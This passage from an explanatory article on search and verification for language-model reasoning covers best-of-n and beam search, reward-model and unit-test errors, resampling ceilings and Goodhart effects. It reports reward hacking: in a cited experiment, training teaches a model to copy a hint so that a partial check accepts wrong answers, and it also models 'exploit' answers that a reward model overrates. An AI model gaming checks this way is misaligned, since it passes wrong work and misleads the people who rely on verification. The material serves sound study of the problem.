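| Beam search | 56.9% | 34.4% | 40.7% | 47,900 | 2.7 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1% | 35.0% | 41.2% | 115,400 | 15.6 |
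| Width-Limited Tree Search | 62.4% | 38.4% | 45.7% | 29,700 | 8.3 |

The improvement over best-of-16 is about seven or eight points for each generator. The token counts make the step-by-step methods look more efficient than they are, because they include only what the generator writes. When used as scorers, the Qwen3 models also write long assessments, once per finished solution in best-of-n but after every step in the other methods. In the Llama test, Width-Limited Tree Search took seven times as long as best-of-16.

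Backtracking contributes less of the gain than the table suggests. Without prefix deletion and early stopping, the method scored 41.7% with Qwen3-14B. Xu and colleagues also ran beam search with a smaller budget than in the table, and it scored 41.3% with the same amount of generated text. Prefix deletion raised the method's score to 44.9%, and adding early stopping raised it to 45.7%. Most of the advantage over beam search therefore seems to come from trying different beginnings.

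Xu and colleagues also report that the search backtracked at least once in 110 of 111 successful runs on two mathematics competitions. This alone doesn't show that backtracking helped, because nearly all unsuccessful runs may have backtracked too. Stronger evidence is that in 19 of the successful runs, the search reached a wrong final answer before finding and returning a right one. Beam search could not have gone back in this way, although best-of-n can also produce a right solution after a wrong one by starting again.

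### Exposure to the scorer's errors

The procedures differ most in how often they depend on the score. The next table compares them for solutions of ten steps.

| Procedure | Steps generated | What the reward model scores | Can it return to a dropped path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 160 | 16 finished solutions | Drops nothing before the end |
| Beam search, N = 16 | 160 | 16 partial solutions at each of 10 depths | No |
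| Lookahead search, N = 16, k = 3 | Up to 640 | 16 trial continuations at each depth | No |
| Width-Limited Tree Search, W = 8, N = 16 | Up to 96 without prefix deletion | Every step once | Yes, below the deepest full level |

In best-of-n, the generator writes all the candidates before the reward model scores any, so a scoring error can only lead to a wrong choice among them. In a step-by-step search, the scores also determine which partial solutions the generator continues, so an early error affects every later step. If a search had only one good path and a 5% chance of dropping it at each depth, the path would survive ten depths about 60% of the time and twenty depths about 36%.

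Step-by-step search also selects much more strongly than best-of-16, which keeps one solution in sixteen. Keeping the top quarter ten times in a row favours solutions that, very roughly, one unguided attempt in a million (4¹⁰) would produce. Beam search can therefore find good solutions that the generator would almost never write unaided, but it can just as well find rare solutions that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

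Liu and colleagues ran searches with the same generator and budget but with two reward models from one developer. One reward model led to solutions almost twice as long as the other did. It had also been trained on longer solutions, which averaged 333 tokens, compared with 237 for the other model. In one case they examined, the reward model trained on shorter solutions gave high scores to short answers, and the search ended in a wrong one.

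Early scores are also less reliable than late ones. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between a partial solution's score and the correctness of its final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with a mathematical generator from the same family, and none of the step-by-step methods beat best-of-8. Beam search reached 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, compared with 72.7% for best-of-8, and both generated much more text. At least one of the eight candidates was right for 79.8% of the problems, so the generator found some correct solutions that the reward model failed to rank first. Their version of Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree searches. This fits their explanation that the early scores are the weak point.

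Even very small scoring errors can add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a generator writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the search should return strings without c, each with equal probability. The scorer is exact, except that it overrates any partial string ending in a. The search chooses each letter with a probability proportional to its score. If the scorer overrates these strings by 10%, the chance of an a rises from 50% to 52.4%, a small change for one letter. But in a string of 1,000 letters, the search will produce about 524 a's on average, a number that correct sampling would reach or exceed only about 7% of the time. The group proposes random backtracking as a remedy.

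A step-by-step search can also reserve an external reward model for complete answers. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a version that ranks partial solutions by the generator's own probabilities, estimated from sampled continuations.

### When guidance at each step helps

Whether the benefit of guidance outweighs this exposure depends on the generator, the reward model and the problem. Liu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with generators from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and reward models from 1.5 to 72 billion. Search with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math reward models improved steadily as the budget grew, and usually beat best-of-n. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow reward models, best-of-n was usually better, and step-by-step search with Llama-3.1-8B did worse than majority voting. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the reward models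 having to score solutions unlike those they were trained on. They also found that search generally worked better with reward models that were better at locating errors.

Step-by-step search worked better than best-of-n overall for small generators, but worse for the largest. Below 7 billion parameters, best-of-n worked better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. At 72 billion, best-of-n was best at every level of difficulty. A strong generator usually gets individual steps right, so there are fewer errors to correct by using the scores. Snell and colleagues found a similar pattern with a single generator. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets and on fairly hard problems, but often did worse at large budgets. No method made much progress on the hardest problems.

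The total gain also shrinks as the generator gets better. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results on MATH-500, using the best search method they found for each generator.

| Generator | One attempt | Majority voting | Best guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

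The comparison in their paper's title comes from a larger search. With a budget of 512, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 72.2% of these problems, while Llama-3.1-405B solved 71.4% with one attempt, a difference of four problems out of 500. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the small model solved 10.0% and the large one 23.3%. The title also leaves out the reward model, which may be far larger than the generator and contribute much of the mathematical knowledge. With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 88.0% to 91.0%.

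Khalifa and colleagues found that a better scorer also helps when the generator and search method stay the same. In beam search on 100 MATH problems, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher with their 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM, which writes out a check before scoring, than with a conventional process reward model built on the same base model. Averaging four checks for each score added more than 5 further points.

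Differences in the scorer may also explain why Xu and colleagues found clear gains from step-by-step search and Cinquin and colleagues found none. In the Qwen3 tests, the scorer had a considerable advantage because it reasoned at length about each step, while the generator wrote without such reasoning. Xu and colleagues tested the opposite case by having Llama-3.1-8B score its own output in place of a trained reward model. Width-Limited Tree Search fell from 62.4% to 45.1%, beam search from 56.9% to 42.5% and best-of-16 from 54.3% to 40.2%, barely above the 39.6% that Llama reached in a single attempt. Changing the scorer lowered each method's result by at least 14 points, whereas the best and worst methods differed by at most about 8 points under either scorer.

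## Feedback from running or checking a solution

In the searches described so far, a trained model scored the candidates. For some tasks, a system can instead use environmental feedback, such as results from unit tests, a proof checker or a simulator. This feedback comes from running or checking the candidate, whereas a reward model's score is an estimate based on earlier examples.

In the coat problem, a program can do this kind of check by taking 20% off each proposed old price and comparing the result with 120 euros. A price of 150 euros gives 120, so candidates B and C pass. A price of 144 euros gives 115.20, so candidate D fails, even if it is well written.

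But someone has to write the condition first. If that person misreads the question and writes "the old price minus 20% of 120 equals 120", the program will do the arithmetic correctly but accept 144 and reject the right answer, 150.

### What a pass is evidence of

A high score from a reward model is evidence that a candidate resembles solutions that people preferred or that reached right answers. A passed unit test is more direct evidence, because it shows that the program returned the expected output, but it covers only one input. A simulation shows how a design behaves under the simulator's version of physics. A proof checker provides the strongest evidence, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement for every case the statement covers.

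Exact checking can handle very long proofs. In 2012, after about six years of work, a team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of the odd-order theorem, a result about finite groups whose original 1963 proof is about 250 pages long. A reward model could not have given the same assurance, because a proof of this length depends on thousands of steps, and a scorer that is right 99.9% of the time would still accept some invalid ones.

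The checker verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. A mistake in a definition can make a theorem easier to prove than intended, just as the misread condition made 144 the "right" price of the coat. People still have to compare the definitions and the final statement with the mathematics they know, but this is far less to read than the proof.

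### Which candidates a check can judge

A reward model can score any text, including an essay or half a solution, but a check requires a condition that a program can test and a candidate complete enough to run. Brown and colleagues used five sets of tasks, three of which came with a check: a proof checker for formal mathematics, and test suites for competitive programming and for software bugs. The other two, both sets of mathematical word problems, had no check that a system could use while answering.

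Even for programs, tests often come only from benchmarks. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that human-written tests are rarely available in real use, so a system would have to generate its own. Those tests may reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones.

Partial solutions are even harder to check. A half-written function usually can't run. A proof assistant can confirm that each finished step of a proof is correct and display what remains to be proved, but it can't determine whether the remainder is provable from there.

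Machine design has the same limitation. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BesiegeField, a test environment built on *Besiege*, a computer game about building machines. A language model writes a program that attaches wheels, springs, hinges and other parts one by one. The simulator then runs the machine and measures, for example, how far it throws a boulder. In one procedure, several language-model agents build the machine module by module, and the environment discards partial machines whose parts don't fit together. This check can't show which of the remaining half-built catapults will throw well, so a step-by-step search has to finish each one or rely on a prediction to rank them.

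### What the scorers failed to recognise

Brown and colleagues' 2024 experiments gave an early measure of how much checking solutions helps. On SWE-bench Lite, where test suites identified the successful attempts, 250 attempts raised the share of problems solved from 15.9% to 56%. On MATH, accuracy when selecting by reward model or by vote levelled off between a hundred and several hundred candidates, while pass@n kept rising. Both MATH measures used the same candidates, so the gap between them is the share of problems where a correct candidate was available but the selection method failed to pick it.

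If the generator had reached those answers by luck after nonsensical reasoning, for instance, nobody could have recognised them as right. To check, the group read 105 solutions to school mathematics problems, all with right final answers, written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them, including 11 of the 15 for problems that the model solved at most one time in ten. Three of the other four were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. The solutions therefore contained evidence that a better scorer could have used, and the process reward models described in the previous section do use it better.

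The 56% figure relies on the same tests to pick out the successful attempts and to grade them, and a developer with a new bug doesn't normally have such tests in advance. The same limitation applies to the group's cost comparison, in which five attempts per problem with a cheap model solved 29.6% of the benchmark for $10.80, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. Both results show how often at least one attempt succeeds when reliable tests are already available to identify it.

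### What a failure reveals

A conventional reward model returns a single number, but a failed test can come with the input, the expected output and the actual output, and a simulator can supply a full record of the motion. A generator given this information can revise a candidate instead of starting over.

In the machine-design experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this extra information helps. A language model revised a boulder-throwing machine over several rounds of tree search, with one of three kinds of feedback:

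- The score only.
- Basic feedback, which adds the boulder's greatest distance and height and its position every 0.2 seconds.
- Full feedback, which also lets an agent ask about particular parts, such as the speed of the throwing arm during a given interval.

The table gives the average simulation score of each model's final machines.

| Model | Score only | Basic feedback | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
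| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.68 | 14.89 | 15.73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5.75 | 8.50 | 9.10 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.81 | 4.05 | 5.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.76 | 4.37 | 4.82 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 4.79 | 4.89 | 4.62 |
| o3 | 7.05 | 4.06 | 5.34 |

Across the six models, the mean rises from 5.5 with the score alone to 6.8 with a record of where the boulder went, and to 7.5 with targeted questions added, so the record accounts for more of the gain than the questions do. Four models improved at each stage, Doubao Seed 1.6 hardly changed, and o3 did best with the score alone. With full feedback, each model's average comes from only two to six working machines, so the results for single models are uncertain. The overall trend fits the group's explanation that a score can rank machines but often doesn't show which attachment or support caused the failure.

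In the same experiments, the group also replaced the tree search with a random procedure that kept any valid revision, regardless of its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached 15.02, close to its 15.73 with tree search and far above its 9.68 with tree search and only scores as feedback. For this model, the content of the feedback apparently mattered more than selecting the best machine in each round.

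Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, make a general argument for richer feedback. A search that learns only which of two candidates is better has to find the direction of improvement by trial and error, and this becomes very slow when a candidate can vary in many ways. A written reason such as "make sure the legs are connected to the body", from one of their drawing tasks, suggests a direction at once. Their method works as follows:

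1. Ask a language model for an improved version of the best candidate so far, and show it all earlier feedback.
2. Compare the new version with the best one, and record both the preference and a written explanation.
3. Keep the better of the two, add the explanation to the record and repeat.

This procedure, using a program that estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, found molecules that scored above the 99.9th percentile of a database of more than 260,000 compounds. The group also used it to improve the instructions given to a language model, and compared it with reinforcement learning that received only numerical rewards. With an equal number of trial runs, the procedure reached 60.0% on a fact-verification benchmark, against 38.7% for reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written feedback, because the procedure rewrote instructions while reinforcement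 learning changed the model's weights. A rival method that also uses written feedback reached 52.3%.

A model can also write explanations without running anything. In the drawing tasks, a language model that can process images compared the pictures and wrote the reasons. A generative verifier can do the same for a mathematical solution. But its explanation is a prediction, and if it confidently describes a mistake that isn't there, it will send the next revision in the wrong direction. The boulder's recorded path can't include an invented mistake, although the generator may still misread it. Zhang and colleagues found that language models tended to keep making local edits to their first mechanism, whereas human players more often started again with a different one.

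### How checks go wrong

Reward models make errors that correlate with features such as length, tone or a step's position. A pass/fail check can reject a correct candidate (a *false negative*) or accept a wrong one (a *false positive*). These errors usually recur when the check is repeated. For example, a wrong program that passes a fixed set of tests once will normally pass them every time.

Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems they could examine rejected solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct. Some tests accepted only one particular output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem had ruled out. In SWE-bench Lite, the tests for 11.3% of the problems gave inconsistent results when the group ran them repeatedly on the same candidate. Two of those problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order,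 so a solution that does not sort the items passes only on some runs. A search that makes hundreds of attempts is more likely than a single attempt to produce a faulty solution that passes by chance.

Stroebl and colleagues describe a typical false positive. One model's program, which was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, did so but also turned every number into an integer, so 2.5 became 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers. Such gaps are also common in the tests used for training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit by Rajan of two collections of software tasks, in which between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

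A simulator's score is also a proxy. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues used throwing distance as a training reward, they added penalties for machines that roll or carry the boulder, because these would move it far without throwing it. The binding scores in Lee and colleagues' molecule experiment are computed predictions, so the molecules they found with exceptional scores might still bind poorly in a laboratory.

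### The ceiling on resampling

The effect of false positives on search is easiest to see in the simplest procedure, which draws candidates until one passes the check and returns it. Suppose each draw independently has probability p of being right and passing, and probability f of being wrong but passing. With probability 1 − p − f it fails, and the system draws again.

The chance that the system stops at draw k with a right answer is (1 − p − f)ᵏ⁻¹ × p, because the first k − 1 draws have to fail. Adding this up over all k gives

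p + (1 − p − f)p + (1 − p − f)²p + … = p / (p + f).

Stroebl and colleagues identify the upper limit for resampling as the probability that a candidate is right given that it passed. If each draw has probability p of being right and passing, and probability f of being wrong and passing, this limit is p / (p + f). With p = 0.05 and f = 0.02, it is 0.05 / 0.07, or 71%. If the system gives up after n draws, the limit is multiplied by the chance that at least one draw has passed, 1 − (1 − p − f)ⁿ.

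| Maximum number of draws | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 36.9% | 14.7% | 48.4% |
| 50 | 69.5% | 27.8% | 2.7% |
| No limit | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0% |

Only a better check or a better generator can raise the values in the last row. With an exact check, f is zero and the limit is 100% for any problem the generator can solve at all. If a check has false positives, false negatives lower the limit further. For example, a test suite that rejects half of the right solutions reduces p to 0.025, and the limit falls to 56%. Stroebl and colleagues consider false negatives less serious because a system can keep drawing solutions, but drawing more makes up for them only when f is zero.

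Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling for real models using HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and HumanEval+, an extended version with many more tests. They drew at least 200 solutions per task from each model, checked them with the original tests, and used the extended tests to decide which were correct. Models that were less accurate on single attempts had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the original tests, and the relationship was nearly linear. For several weaker models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not have matched that accuracy with any amount of resampling. The pattern was similar on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks.

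This seems to conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that weaker models given many attempts outperformed single attempts by GPT-4o on programming problems. Grading explains part of the difference. When the same tests select and grade a solution, every false positive counts as a success, which hides the ceiling. But Brown and colleagues also found that weaker models overtook GPT-4o on formal proofs, where this objection doesn't apply.

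Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a solution is wrong if it passes the original tests but fails the extra ones, apart from tasks they excluded because the tests were visibly broken. However, the extra tests also contain mistakes. Zhang later examined 2,821 solutions to MBPP tasks that a small model had written during training and that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Under written rules that people had settled, only 47.6% of these solutions were definitely wrong. The true ceilings may therefore be higher than the published ones, at least on MBPP, but there is still a real limit because nearly half of the solutions were definitely wrong.

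### When a wrong answer costs something

The table counts a wrong answer as no worse than none. A bug that passes the tests can do more damage than a task left undone, so Stroebl and colleagues also gave each right answer a reward of 1, each wrong one a penalty of c, and no answer a reward of 0. For a single problem and up to n draws, the expected reward is

(1 − (1 − p − f)ⁿ) × (p − c × f) / (p + f).

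The first factor grows with n, and the second doesn't depend on n. If c is smaller than p / f, which is 2.5 in the example, every further draw helps. If c is larger, the best number of draws is zero.

When a system works on many problems without knowing which are hard, the expected reward peaks at an intermediate number of draws. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58% of the tasks were easy, with 87% of draws correct, and 42% were hard, with 13% correct. A quarter of the wrong solutions passed the tests. As a result, about 96% of passing solutions are correct on easy tasks, but only 37% are on hard ones. The first draw produces a passing solution for most of the easy tasks, so later draws go mainly to the hard ones. With a penalty of 1, these estimates give an expected reward of 0.45 for one draw, 0.47 for two and 0.46 for three, and the reward then declines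 towards 0.43.

In the group's experiments with actual samples, the best maximum number of draws was similarly small. It was five or fewer for all four models compared when the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one. At higher penalties, it was sometimes best not to attempt the tasks at all. The best maximum varied considerably between models. For the Code Llama models, the share of false positives grew more slowly, so the best maximum at low penalties was much higher. The group found no explanation for the difference.

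With a pass/fail check and no penalty, drawing more candidates never lowers the chance of a right answer to a given problem. The search stops at the first candidate that passes, and the check cannot rank passing candidates, so the search returns right and wrong ones in the fixed ratio p to f. With a graded score, accuracy can fall instead of levelling off if wrong candidates are over-represented among the highest scores. Graded feedback from the environment, such as a throwing distance, carries the same risk as a learned score.

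### Training against a faulty check

Resampling keeps p and f fixed because it leaves the generator unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes both. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a small task to show how much harm this can do. The model has to replace six digits according to given rules and produce a twelve-digit answer, but the check covers only the last two digits. Each prompt contains a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so a model that copies the hint passes.

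The group trained a model with half a billion parameters for 20 rounds. On prompts held back from training, the share of answers that the check accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. A search that instead kept the original model and resampled until an answer passed would have returned correct answers about 44% of the time (30.5 / 69.5, treating all prompts as alike), however many attempts it made. Training went far below that level because each update makes accepted answers more likely, whether right or wrong. As copied answers become a larger share of the accepted ones, they also contribute more to the next update.

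Moya and colleagues designed the task to invite this error, and training with ordinary test suites can do less harm. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding it with either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but on tasks held back from training, the model trained with them ended only 0.2 points behind the other. The share of rewarded false positives stayed roughly constant over the 400 training steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so training behaved much like resampling. The models were small and the training short, so the result doesn't rule out growth in that share in longer runs.

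### Combining tests with other judgements

Running the same tests more often can't reveal which passing solutions are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for training. They show that a complete record of answers and verdicts looks the same whether every accepted answer is right or some are wrong, so detecting the errors requires other information. In their digit task, they revealed the true labels of a randomly chosen quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, and used these audits to steer training away from errors. Correctness on the test prompts reached 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without audits, though the audit labels were all correct, which is true of few real audits.

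A reward model is a second source of evidence that takes fewer resources. In the earlier example, passing candidates are right 71% of the time. Adding a reward model that accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones raises the ceiling to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.006), or 88%. But if the reward model also accepts 90% of the wrong ones, because the bugs that the tests miss look harmless to it too, the ceiling stays at 71%. The gain depends on how well the reward model judges solutions that have already passed, and its accuracy on solutions in general may be a poor guide to that.

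There is some evidence that wrong solutions which pass the available tests are hard to judge. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang asked two leading language models to assess their own solutions that had passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extra ones. The models recognised their errors only weakly, and even the best judge did far worse on these errors than on those of a weaker model. The experiment covered only two models and one benchmark, but it suggests caution about using a generator to screen its own passing solutions.

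Combining visible tests with a scoring model can still improve results. Doing so raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified by about five points, but Anthropic did not report separate figures for the two stages.

The machine-design experiments do separate the stages. One language model criticises each design before any simulation and another revises it, then further rounds of revision use simulator feedback. On the throwing task, the average score after the first revision was higher with the critic than without it for five of seven models. With the critic, the average was 8.18 rather than 5.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0 rather than 3.08 for o3. The simulator rounds then raised the average for all six models that completed them, to 15.73 for Gemini and 5.34 for o3. Part of that gain is automatic, because the search keeps the machines that score best in the simulator.

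On a second task, building a vehicle that travels as far as possible, revision based on criticism alone cut Gemini's average from 27.85 to 17.81, and simulator feedback then raised it to 29.96. For Claude Opus 4's three working vehicles, criticism instead raised the average from 2.96 to 36.18. The average was down to 26.59 after the simulator rounds, although the best of the three had improved slightly.

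## Why the highest score can pick out errors

A candidate's score has two parts:

score = true quality + error

The error is positive if the scorer overrates the candidate and negative if it underrates it. In the coat example, dividing the teacher's marks by ten puts them on the same scale as the scores. The errors for candidates A to D are then +0.15, −0.18, −0.16 and +0.71. Best-of-4 returned D, the candidate with the largest error. Each score is the sum of the candidate's quality and the error, so a candidate can get the highest score through either high quality or a large positive error.

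### The winner's curse

Economists call this effect the *winner's curse* when it happens in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated it and so pays too much. Khalaf and colleagues apply the term to best-of-n. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the effect applies to decisions in general. People who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average.

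Suppose three candidates are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate picked at random has an average error of zero. The highest-scoring candidate has an average error of 0.85, because its error is the largest of the three.

The largest error grows with the number of candidates. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the probability of an error above x falls roughly like e^(−x²/2σ²). Among n candidates, the largest error lies near the value that one error in n exceeds. Setting e^(−x²/2σ²) equal to 1/n and solving for x gives

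largest error ≈ σ√(2 ln n).

The largest error grows slowly with n. By the formula, doubling it requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 100 candidates to 100 million. The formula also gives somewhat high values at practical sizes. For n = 100 it gives 3.03σ, while the exact average is 2.51σ.

### What normal errors cost

Candidates usually differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. If quality and error are independent and both normal, the expected quality of a candidate with score s is

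average quality + (s − average score) × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Gao and colleagues interpret this as the search dividing its effort between finding quality and finding errors, in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, half of the gain in score is real, so a candidate that scores 4 points above the average is on average only 2 points better. The next table applies the formula to best-of-n, with quality and error each having a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

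| n | Best quality among the candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Errors of this kind make search much less efficient. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's true quality averages 2.29, which a scorer without errors would reach with fewer than 60. But adding candidates never lowers this average, because a higher score always comes with a higher expected quality. Increasing the variance of the errors only makes the average rise more slowly.

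Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this *regressional Goodhart*. They list it as one of four ways that optimising a substitute can break its relationship to the goal, and they consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The two views are compatible. The formula above applies Bayes' rule and gives the right discount for the winner's score, but if every error has the same variance, the discount leaves the ranking unchanged and best-of-n returns the same candidate.

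The correction changes the choice only when the scorer is more reliable on some candidates than on others. Suppose quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Best-of-n would pick a candidate with a score of 3 and an error variance of 3 over one with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25, although the first has an expected quality of 0.75 and the second has an expected quality of 1.6.

### A rare exploit

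A small change to the example makes the true reward fall. Ordinary answers still have normal quality and equal, independent normal errors. But one answer in 1,000 is an *exploit*, which always outscores every ordinary answer and has a true quality of −2. An exploit might contain a phrase that the reward model greatly overrates.

| n | Chance of at least one exploit | True quality without exploits | True quality with exploits |
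|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 2.72 | −2.0 |

The expected true quality peaks at about 1.43 with around 70 candidates. Beyond about 750, best-of-n does worse on average than returning a single random answer. The selected answer's score keeps rising because the exploit has the highest score. Making the exploit ten times rarer moves the peak to around 500 candidates and raises it to about 1.9, but the true quality still ends up at −2.

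An ordinary test of the scorer would hardly reveal the problem. The scorer ranks the better of two random answers higher 75.0% of the time without exploits and 74.9% of the time with them. The difference is small because only one pair in 500 contains an exploit.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this second effect *extremal Goodhart*. Selection pushes the system into an extreme region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. They describe two ways this can happen. In one, the measure is a simplification that fits the ordinary range well but fails outside it. In the other, the relationship itself changes, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can handle and its readings become too low.

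Gao and colleagues illustrate the first with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a search will then favour answers far longer than any useful one. Gao and colleagues think that extremal effects are mainly responsible for the decline in the curves they fitted to their experiments. *Embedded Agency* points out that these effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the behaviour changes sharply. In the example above, a developer who looked at 100 random answers would have a 90% chance of seeing no exploit.

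### Light and heavy tails

The exploit is an extreme case of a more general pattern, which depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, such as a power law where it falls like 1/x². Other distributions, including the normal distribution, are *light-tailed*.

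The tail matters because best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, which is like setting a bar that rises with n. The next table shows how many times more likely a good answer (quality 1) is to clear the bar than a worthless one (quality 0).

| Errors | Bar at 3 | Bar at 6 | Bar at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 17 | 291 | 14,800 |
| Exponential, average 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
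| Power law, a share 1/x^2.5 above x | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

When errors are normally distributed, raising the score threshold gives good answers a greater advantage, because errors large enough to lift a worthless answer over the threshold become extremely rare. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same. With power-law errors, it disappears as the threshold rises, because an error above 9 is hardly more common than one above 10. The highest score then goes to whichever candidate happened to get an enormous error.

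In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out how this affects the quality of the selected options, assuming that the errors are independent of quality. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if pushing the measure further is useless and *strong* if it is harmful.

- If quality and errors are both normal, the correlation between score and quality among the top candidates fades to zero, but extremely slowly, and the true quality keeps rising.
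- If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential, the true quality rises and then stays level, which is the weak form. The plateau is at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at 0.77 if it is 0.25.
- If quality is spread in the same way and errors follow a power law, the true quality rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average without any selection. This is the strong form.

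In the third case, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Under the power law in the table, errors above x average 5x/3. To score at least 10, an answer of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9. Such errors average 15, so the average score is 16. An answer of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10, and its average score is 16.7. Among answers that score at least 10, those of quality 0 therefore score higher on average than those of quality 1.

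For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can start to do harm once the share of candidates selected is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of quality. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.99, this ratio is 0.14. Best-of-7 selects roughly the top 14%, so stricter selection than that could already be counterproductive. A high correlation therefore guarantees little if the errors are heavy-tailed, but this result doesn't apply to light-tailed errors.

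The result depends on whether quality or the errors have the heavier tail. If quality also follows a power law, with a heavier tail than the errors, an extreme score is most likely due to extreme quality, and the measure works very well among the highest scores. If the errors have the much heavier tail, the decline can come very late. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it starts only when the selection keeps about one option in four million.

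Errors can behave like this without following a power law. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scorer is exactly right on 99% of answers but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 on the other 1%. An answer that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 2.6, because its score is probably exact. An answer that scores 5 has an expected quality of only 0.2. Reward models make larger errors on unfamiliar kinds of answers, so such a mixture is plausible.

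### Heavy tails and a limit on KL divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning can fail completely to protect against the reward model's errors if the scores are heavy-tailed.

Suppose a share 1/x³ of the generator's answers score above x, so that one in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. A system that returns one of these answers once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the generator, has an average score at least 10 points higher. Its KL divergence from the generator is only about 0.0003 nats. If the very high scores came from errors in the reward model, the true reward has hardly changed, because the system behaves like the generator the other 99,999 times. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, where the proxy reward can be made arbitrarily high while the true reward is no higher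 than the generator's.

The proof shows that such systems exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't expect training to find them in every case. Best-of-n can't produce the one in the proof, because n alone determines how strongly it favours high scores. Kwa and colleagues also studied a simpler method that is much closer to search, which accepts only answers that score above a threshold. They assume that errors are independent of quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of accepted answers returns to what it would be without selection. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality grows without limit.

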